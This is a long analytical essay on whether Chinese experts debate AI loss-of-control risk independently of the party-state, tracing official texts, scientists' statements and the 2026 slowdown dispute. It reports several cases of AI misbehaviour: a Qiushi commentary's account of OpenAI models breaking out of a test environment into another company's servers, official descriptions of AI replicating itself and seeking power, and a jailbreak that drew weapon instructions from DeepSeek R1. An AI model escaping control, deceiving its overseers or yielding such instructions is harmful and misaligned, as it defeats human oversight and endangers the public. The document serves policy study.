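# Is there independent debate about AI risk in China?

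## What independence means in China's system, and what the state itself says about AI risk

China and the United States build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which specialists call frontier AI. Since about 2020, several of China's leading computer scientists have warned publicly that future systems could act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. This danger is usually called loss of control, or *shikong* in Chinese. Government documents now also use the phrase, and President Xi Jinping used it in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. The warnings come from a country where the Communist Party censors speech and decides what technology is for. The Party also directs the government, and the two rule as a single system called the party-state.

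Observers disagree about whether this talk is sincere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, collected Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) and reads them as showing a desire to coordinate on the problem. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has been more guarded. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risks from a summit in Britain. Looking back on that moment in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan wrote that it remained to be seen whether such acts reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". The most sceptical view is that the scientists' warnings are also part of that manoeuvring.

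### Three hypotheses and five tests

People disagree about whether the debate is genuine partly because they mean different things by the word. They may be asking about candour (people say what they believe), disagreement (they say different things), autonomy (the party-state did not choose the speaker, the subject or the conclusion) or influence (what they say changes policy).

It is easy to have one of these four qualities without the others. A scientist who repeats an official slogan and believes it can be candid without being autonomous. Two ministries can disagree in print through their house experts, even though the experts on both sides work for the state. A retired professor may be candid and autonomous but have no readers in power. Candour is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, so most of the usable evidence is about the other three.

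Three hypotheses cover the range of opinion. Under *state-directed discourse*, officials determine what experts say about AI risk, either by instructing them or because experts have learned which views help or end a career. Much of the talk is then signalling, meaning that people say things for their effect on an audience, such as foreign governments, whether or not they believe them. Under *bounded debate*, experts really disagree, but within limits that the party-state sets and can move. Under *autonomous debate*, experts choose their own subjects and conclusions, and treat the state's position as one more opinion that they may reject.

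Five questions help to tell these apart.

| Test | State-directed discourse predicts | Bounded debate predicts | Autonomous debate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the speaker raise the risk before the state did? | No. Experts follow official wording | Often, on matters the leadership has not settled | Yes, with no link to the official calendar |
| Did the speaker contradict the state's position? | No | On methods and details, rarely on basic goals | Yes, on basic goals too |
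| Did the speaker say it in Chinese, to a domestic audience? | Mainly abroad, or at home only once the state has said it | Yes, perhaps in milder words | Yes, in the same words as abroad |
| Do speakers disagree with one another? | Only in tone | Yes, on how likely the danger is and what to do | Yes, and also on the state's own conduct |
| Did speaking or acting cost them anything? | No. The talk brings rewards | Little inside the limits, a good deal outside them | Sometimes, and they carry on regardless |

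No single test can establish that a speaker is independent. Officials sometimes let a professor float an idea before they adopt it, so a warning that comes before official policy may still have been directed. A lack of punishment is especially hard to interpret, because it could equally mean that the state is tolerant or that the speaker is obedient. It is informative only when the speaker has also contradicted someone powerful.

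Suppose that in June 2023 a professor tells a domestic audience at a Beijing conference, in Chinese, that nobody knows how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers, and that companies should stop training larger models until somebody does. By then one ministry's advisers had written that AI should stay under human control, but no Chinese regulator had described how control might fail, so the professor is raising the problem before regulators do. The call to stop also contradicts a long-standing Party phrase that Sheehan quotes, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Suppose too that the next speaker, from an AI company, calls the fear premature, and that a year later the professor still sits on a government advisory committee. This case would be hard to explain as state-directed discourse. It would fit bounded debate, if the limits were wide in 2023, but it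 would also fit autonomous debate. To tell those two apart, one would need to know what happened to somebody who went further, for instance by blaming the Party for the race to build AI.

If the same professor said in English, in Geneva in August 2026, that AI must always remain under human control, he would be repeating Xi Jinping's words from the month before. He might mean them, but the remark would fit all three hypotheses about equally well, so it wouldn't be evidence for any of them.

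### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan explains that it can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers call AI safety, to the cybersecurity of models, or to "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of a system's output. China's internet regulator required companies to complete *anquan* evaluations in its first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The evaluations were meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights, so translating the term as "safety evaluation" would mislead readers.

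Official translators do not settle what *anquan* means either, since the bilingual text of the July 2026 speech renders it as "security" in one place, "safety and security" in another and "safe" in a third. The state's concerns about AI are similarly broad. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal AI risks, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that people using AI to tear society apart are a more immediate fear for Beijing than rogue machines.

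So the number of Chinese documents that mention "AI *anquan*" is a poor measure of how many discuss loss of control. Identifying those requires looking for descriptions of a system that copies itself, evades its operators or pursues goals nobody gave it.

### Where experts have room

How freely experts can speak depends a good deal on when they speak. In Sheehan's account, AI policymaking in China starts with events outside government, such as a new kind of app or the arrival of ChatGPT. Scholars, journalists and companies then debate what the problem is and what to do about it, in what he calls the "world of ideas". Ministries draw on that debate when they draft rules, and they often send a draft back for another round. Top leaders set priorities, usually in a few broad phrases, and give authority to the most important documents.

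Those phrases are broad enough to leave room for debate. An instruction to keep AI "controllable" does not specify which tests officials should require or which models they should cover. In China, academics often supply those details. Sheehan notes that scholars fill the government's advisory bodies and that business leaders are less eager than their American counterparts to shape public debate. Several agencies also compete to lead on AI governance, so each has reason to listen to people with ideas. Until the leadership decides an issue, experts have no settled position to violate, but afterward public debate narrows to how to carry out the decision.

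The best-documented case began in April 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the reaction as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly for similar ones. The final version, issued in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

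Experts inside China openly contradicted a state draft and got results, which is not what one would expect if the state directed the debate. But they were asking for looser rules when the leadership wanted growth and was already inclined to agree. China's economy had expanded by only 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The 2023 episode therefore does not show whether anyone could win a rule that slowed the industry down.

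### The official record, 2017 to 2026

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It promised "safe, reliable and controllable" development and listed worries about jobs, law and ethics, privacy and international relations. Sheehan judges that when senior leaders used this formula in those years, they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology rather than the technical safety of the systems. The plan also used a Chinese term that can mean either "general-purpose AI" or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, readers could safely take the term to mean "general-purpose AI" in 2017 but no longer can, because the 2026 Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose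 large models.

In September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that included a phrase closer to the concerns of safety researchers, a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms came from one ministry and were not legally binding. In October 2023, Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for international rules, which included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The spread of this wording from a committee of scholars to the head of the Party is decent evidence that the scholars had influence, but weaker evidence that they had autonomy, since the committee was itself an organ of the state.

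In July 2023, between the publication of those two documents, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, made the point more vividly to the Security Council. MIRI quotes him warning against AI becoming "a runaway wild horse" and calling for mankind to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The speech counts for little on the third test because he was addressing diplomats abroad.

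The July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for years ahead, was domestic and carried far more weight. It called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan inferred the meaning of *anquan*, the word translated here as "safety", from the surrounding text. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the document covers AI-generated content elsewhere. He concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Authorised commentators then differed on what the sentence covered. An official explainer discussed employment, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

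The Cyberspace Administration has described the danger itself, in an AI Safety Governance Framework issued under its guidance in a new version each September since 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises the first two versions. According to the 2024 version, it could not be ruled out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could cause this, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. On the test of timing, the state was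 late, since the director of a major Chinese laboratory had co-written a paper on the same danger in 2021, three years before the first framework.

Senior politicians were slower to address AI risk and did so in more general terms. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. A year later, while discussing future technologies in general, Xi mentioned loss of control at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that listed "operational loss of control" among the risks.

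Xi's address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 is the most authoritative text in the series. The official bilingual version, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance") (Xi, 2026), calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This clause was new, but it is a brief part of a long speech that is mostly about growth, open-source software and help for developing countries. MIRI's memo quotes the passage as a warning that AI could escape human control, and omits the words just before it, about keeping AI's direction right and its regulation precise.

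The Party's own outlets then added detail. A week after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, carried a commentary on an incident in which OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI's possible loss of control?"), Zhong (2026) wrote that a growing number of people regard loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction. The article presents two sides. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people are projecting their own habits onto machines. All the experts cited are foreign. Zhong concludes that refusing to develop AI is the wrong response, and that the American preference for letting the market lead helped cause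 the accident.

In mid-November *Qiushi* went further, and its website repeated the argument on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The article covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then turns to a risk it calls "more alarming". It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations, or even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing control of the future) in such an authoritative outlet. The post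 also cautions that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that others may see the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a shift in policy.

### What "control" means in these documents

Rebecca Arcesati, who leads technology research at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, doubts that Chinese leaders and foreign safety researchers are talking about the same thing. She explained why in July 2026 in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech. She writes that "controllability" has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. By contrast, she thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. The speech was Xi's first known use of that phrase about AI specifically. But she finds no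 clear evidence that the leadership worries about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its designers intended.

Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and Arcesati allows that "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models. But she also points to an essay that *Qiushi* published just before the speech under a pen name used for commentaries. The essay is apparently *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of people") (Wen, 2026). She reads human control in the essay as preserving human judgment and power in a society full of AI. People could lose that kind of control even if AI worked exactly as its makers intended.

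In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that the official language changed because Chinese models improved. Officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, she says, but now that the models are approaching the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares the world's worries. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Singer and Sheehan had already found a related pattern since 2017, in which leaders loosened rules when they felt behind and tightened them when they felt strong. On either account, officials could issue stronger warnings even if no expert had persuaded them.

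The November article weakens part of Arcesati's case. "Goals at odds with human expectations" is very nearly a definition of misalignment, and it appeared in Chinese in a Party journal, so the idea has plainly reached the people who write official commentary. How much it influences them is less clear, and the proposed remedies suggest not very much so far. A companion piece from the same day, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), which borrows the title of Xi's speech, recommends red lines, early warning and room for industry to experiment. It does not propose slowing down. Beijing had rejected American calls for a slowdown in September, although the *People's Daily* had printed a scientist's preference for a slightly slower pace that January. The piece also recommends that countries begin cooperating on "low sensitivity" subjects, such as weather warnings and public health.

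On December 1 the *People's Daily* ran an article by Zhang (2026), the head of a provincial academy, titled *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system of AI development"). Zhang takes Xi's sentences on human control as his "fundamental guidance" and sorts the risks under Xi's two headings, inherent and secondary. He classes hallucination, misuse of data and deepfakes as inherent risks. He classes loss of control as a secondary risk, alongside malicious use, which is the reverse of what Arcesati's more hopeful reading would suggest. He asks for research on privacy, robustness, tracing AI-generated content, adversarial testing and detecting abnormal behaviour, but not on how to give a system the right goals.

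## What Chinese scientists and advisers have said, and when

China's internet regulator first described AI escaping human control in September 2024. By then, Chinese scientists had been publishing in Chinese about machines more capable than people for nine years. The scientists came first, but their independence from the state is harder to judge because nearly all of them work for state universities or academies, and several sit on official committees.

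### Early writing in Chinese

Huang Tiejun is a computer scientist at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, he saw no fundamental barrier to building one, partly because machines could repeatedly improve themselves. He was mostly hopeful and thought such a mind might be less petty than ours, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

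In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". They proposed understanding the systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers build them. According to the Logogram essay, much of the paper is muddled. The researchers use "consciousness" in one place for a useful ability to learn and in another for a machine's tendency to evade control. They also recommend evolutionary algorithms as a way to instil human values, then call this extremely difficult a paragraph later. These inconsistencies make the paper look more like researchers thinking aloud than the work of a propaganda office, though it appeared in a state academy's journal.

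Philosophers took up the subject early too. Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, known abroad for his theory of world order, published an article in 2018 on the "near worries" and "distant concerns" of AI. The near worries included lost jobs, which the government's 2017 plan had also listed. The distant concern was a self-aware machine that could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them. Zhao suggested building in a self-destruct mechanism that would trigger if the machine tried to do so.

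Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found the field of AI in China in 1978, said at a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control" of machines while they were still rudimentary. He said people had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence. He has also said that nobody can make a machine intelligent and have it completely obey human control, because intelligence needs some freedom and initiative. This view is hard to reconcile with the state's slogan that AI must always remain under human control. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he benefits commercially when people worry about AI.

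### Three scientists and what they signed

Chinese scientists have signed several open statements that make strong claims about AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

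The IDAIS statement from Beijing in March 2024 is the most specific. It listed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that developers should agree never to permit:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- seeking undue power and influence
- helping people build weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- deceiving its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

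Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2000. He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, and later gave up his American citizenship and joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his teaching. The following month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao told the audience in Chinese that AI brings risks to networks, to society and to human survival. He is a convener of IDAIS and signed its red lines. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control, and he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Few Chinese scientists have more prestige to lose or more protection, so his freedom to speak is weak evidence of what a junior researcher could risk saying.

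Zhang Ya-Qin ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and was president of Baidu until 2019, then founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He signed the extinction statement, the IDAIS red lines and the superintelligence call. The first IDAIS statement, from a meeting he helped to convene in Britain, called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In speeches to Chinese audiences he has proposed a tenth. This difference is consistent with bounded debate, in which scientists would express the same concerns more mildly at home, although he may simply have thought a tenth more achievable.

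Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been discussing AI risk the longest of the three and has the most official posts. He led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which BAAI published with government support. The principles encouraged continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. He served on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance and on a United Nations advisory body, and he heads a safety institute in Beijing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* lists him as co-leader of a World Internet Conference report on managing frontier risks. The internet regulator organises the conference. He signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months, as well as the extinction statement, the red lines and the superintelligence call.

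In July 2023 Zeng, who had several official roles, told the Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a reason to protect people. At the same meeting, China's ambassador gave a much weaker warning, comparing AI to a runaway horse. This fits poorly with the idea that experts only repeat official wording. But the audience was foreign, and a government might be glad to have a scientist express a fear that it did not want to state itself.

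Huang signed both the 2023 pause letter and the Beijing red lines. In mid-2025 an interviewer asked him whether advancing AI and making it safe were contradictory. He answered that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He gave no sign of regretting signing the letter, which he implausibly credited with delaying GPT-5. Still, his emphasis had moved from slowing AI to defending against it more than a year before Beijing rejected a slowdown.

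### Two semi-official voices

Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. Xi later adopted the norms' phrase about human control. Xue also signed the IDAIS red lines and co-wrote the *Science* article. He does not attack the government's goals, but he goes beyond official policy in the details. When he signed a statement saying that no company should build a model that could improve itself, no Chinese rule forbade it.

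Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, seems to take AI risk seriously but stays closer to the official line. She has argued since at least 2020 for talks with Americans on military AI. On a panel in Paris in February 2025 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, she defended open-source AI as the best way to find and fix dangerous flaws. Bengio replied that it also gives criminals access to the technology. China's industrial policy favors open-source AI too, and none of these remarks departs from official policy.

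The order of events, with these people added, looks like this.

| Idea | Chinese experts | A later official text |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could escape control | Beijing AI Principles, 2019; Huang and colleagues, 2021 | Regulator's framework, September 2024 |
| AI must always be under human control | Xue Lan's committee, 2021 | Xi's governance initiative, October 2023 |
| Countries should agree on red lines | IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | *Qiushi* article, November 2026 |
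| Self-improving AI is a distinct danger | IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | Regulator's framework, September 2026 |
| Nobody should build superintelligence for now | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, October 2025 | None. Beijing rejected a slowdown in September 2026 |

Experts typically raised ideas two to three years before they appeared in official texts, which suggests that officials did not start the debate. But the official texts included only ideas that placed little burden on Chinese industry, and the one proposal that would have stopped companies from building something was not adopted.

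### Concordia AI's collection

Much of what foreigners know about these scientists and advisers comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety and works with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* is an interview with Concordia's founder and chief executive, Brian Tse. Concordia published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023 and further editions in 2024 and 2025. According to the accompanying newsletter, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, another edition followed on July 14, 2026. The reports cover regulation, diplomacy, technical research, company practice and expert opinion. To document expert opinion, Concordia gathers speeches, articles, interviews and signatures, and translates the relevant passages.

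The case for a real debate depends partly on who has spoken and on how much work Chinese researchers now do. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports Concordia's count of Chinese papers on AI safety, which rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. This growth is better evidence of sincere interest than signatures on letters, because a research programme takes years and has to attract students and money. But researchers also go where the funding is, and much of China's research funding comes from the state.

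Concordia is not neutral. It exists to promote AI safety, runs a forum at the state-organised World AI Conference, and could not operate in Beijing if officials objected. But it does publish unwelcome results, such as its May 2026 finding that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control stagnated.

The greater problem is sampling. A list of people who have spoken about catastrophic risk is selected for people who worry about it, so we can't use it to judge whether they make up a tenth of China's senior AI researchers or half. One reader of the Logogram essay thought the well of ideas looked "narrow and shallow", given that these were the senior figures its author had picked out. The same reader checked a Georgetown University map of scientific publications and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese authors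 had more than a tenth of the papers. The clusters the reader listed were mostly about fooling or explaining existing models.

### The signalling argument and the reply

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, made the most careful case for scepticism in late 2025. He was responding to an opinion article in *Nature* that urged other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed that July.

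1. China's leaders value AI first as a way to raise the country's standing. The 2017 plan named international status as the main benefit, ahead of security and growth, and in 2018 Xi likened the leading country to the front goose of a flying formation.
2. They use international rules on AI for the same purpose. Xi launched his governance initiative at a gathering for the Belt and Road, China's global investment programme.
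3. When safety conflicts with strategy, strategy wins. Officials know that criminals can misuse models that anyone may download, but open-source AI has been national policy since 2021.
4. Safety in practice lags behind the talk. Colville's team got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax out of DeepSeek's R1 model with an old trick, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave even more detail.
5. Officials have half admitted the motive. The expert commentary on the regulator's 2025 framework explained that it would win "international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

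Colville concludes that an appearance of concern about AI risk may serve the government in ways that run counter to safety. His only claims about the scientists are that some may seem sincere, and that nobody should assume the government shares their convictions or that they can challenge it.

The fifth premise is the strongest because it comes from the regulator's side and the commentary was in Chinese. The fourth is weaker than it looks. People misusing a model to get instructions for making anthrax is a different problem from a model escaping control, and a company can be careless even when a professor is worried. The third has held up fairly well. In October 2026, Concordia reported in its newsletter that China had introduced export controls on AI, but judged that they would not end the release of open models.

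The Logogram essay disputes a cruder version of this view, that the scientists' warnings are "a psyop to hoodwink the barbarians". Its author thinks this unlikely because most of the remarks it cites appeared in Chinese on local platforms, many of them in speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and were not promoted in English. That would have been an incompetent way to deceive foreigners, and the remarks have mainly affected Chinese opinion. The Chinese sources are also enough to refute Thomas Mahnken, an American analyst cited in the essay, who told a Congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected "no parallel conversation" about AI risk was going on in China.

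They don't refute every sceptical objection. A state can direct a message at its own citizens too, and experts can take up a subject because it makes them look farsighted. The essay concedes the second point, but suggests that vanity is likelier the more recent and less substantive a person's engagement is. By that standard, vanity is a less likely motive for Huang and Zeng. Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise judged that the experts behind China's new AI safety association "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophe. Colville could accept all of this, since his criticism is of the government. The two essays conflict much less than their tone suggests, because the scientists can be candid while the state finds their candour useful.

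### The slowdown dispute, September to December 2026

The experts faced a harder test in the autumn of 2026, when an essay proposing to slow AI also attacked China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published it on September 12. He argued that leading laboratories must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and he eventually wanted Chinese cooperation. He also urged the American government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the world.

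ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports two official responses, neither of which argued that frontier AI was safe. On September 13, the state-run *Global Times* called the CEO's essay a "Cold War playbook". The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

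The *Global Times* then interviewed several Chinese analysts, most of whom attacked Amodei's motives. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Li Yong, a trade researcher, called runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose spending had not bought them a decisive lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026), others said that the leaders wanted to turn a temporary advantage into permanent rules. The newspaper itself acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns".

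Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, assumed that AI's risks are real when he criticised US policy in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. He complained that Washington's preoccupation with containing China was pushing aside "safety, governance and long-term risks".

These interviews are poor evidence of what Chinese experts think, because they appeared in English in a state newspaper that had already published its own view and chose the interviewees. Two items in Chinese are more useful. In the DoNews article *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* ("AI is the Nine Yin Manual, but Dario Amodei is no Wang Chongyang"), the columnist She Zongming wrote that the American executives' fears were very reasonable. The title refers to a martial-arts novel in which a master wins a dangerous book and locks it away. She Zongming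 thinks Amodei lacks the standing to do the same, because the master, unlike Amodei, did not make his living by selling what he locked away.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal post on September 13 that went viral. Irene Zhang translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. He says he keeps working because other companies would build the same models without him: "When everyone is this fixated on destroying themselves, I have no choice". He wants frontier AI to be cheap and open, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. He breaks off a passage about AI bringing about communism because he worries it won't clear the censors, but he shows no such caution when writing about the AI race.

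Distrust of Anthropic also predates the official reply. By July 2026, a centre at Fudan University had analysed an earlier proposal for a conditional pause. It gave a fair account of why laboratories in both countries would need to stop together under verification, then discussed how Anthropic had built its "AI safety narrative" over the years. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu gave a different reason for carrying on. He said Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones reported and should speed up.

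In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and Beijing. That same month the regulator had published a third version of its framework, which covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

Amodei published a second essay on November 30, in which he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). OpenAI's Sam Altman published an essay the same day, and both men said that their companies had slowed some of their own work. At a forum in Hong Kong two days later, senior Chinese advisers discussed the idea of slowing down. Kanchwala (2026), *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI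 To Slow Down*, summarises the *South China Morning Post*'s report of their remarks.

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper with Huang, so he has taken this danger seriously for years. The exception may prove broad, since the panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

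Gong Ke, who heads a national institute on AI development strategy, came closest to disputing the danger itself. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He asked for mandatory reporting of incidents and thought evidence and the market should set AI's pace. That July, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website had blamed America's faith in the market for an AI breakout. Xue Lan, who moderated, was more worried, and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

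The speakers disagreed about how controllable AI is, but they all rejected a general slowdown. No Chinese expert quoted in these reports endorsed one. Some had supported the idea earlier. Huang and Zeng signed the pause letter in 2023, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed the call for a prohibition in 2025, and the *People's Daily* printed a scientist's wish for a slightly slower pace in January 2026. These supporters may have kept quiet in the autumn because the government had now taken a position, as bounded debate would predict. It is equally possible that they disliked a plan that came with chip restrictions, or that nobody asked them.

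Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the day's forum for readers in mainland China in Xie (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts and scholars gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"). The report quotes the welcoming speeches on responsible development and Hong Kong's role as a bridge to the world, but does not mention the argument about slowing down.

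## What institutions, companies and legal drafters have done

Speakers on both sides at the Hong Kong forum risked little. Founding an institute, testing models or drafting a law takes months or years of work, and often needs money and official permission. Such work therefore shows better than speeches do what people in China want done about AI risk, and what the party-state lets them do.

### A safety institute without staff

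In February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They called it China's version of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain and the United States had announced in late 2023 to test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to years of manoeuvring by well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the former diplomat Fu Ying.

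The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists, responding to the physicist Max Tegmark, were enthusiastic about having one. A month later the Third Plenum called for AI oversight systems, and rival groups began to compete for the role. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The body that finally launched in Paris was a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose between them.

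Officials probably did not plan the institute from the start as a message to foreigners, since it took eight months of rival bids to create. But the result suited the government well. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association did not test models itself. Its website was only in English, and its phone number and address belonged to Tsinghua University. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the founders are sincere, but conclude that the government probably backed them mainly to get a place in international discussions.

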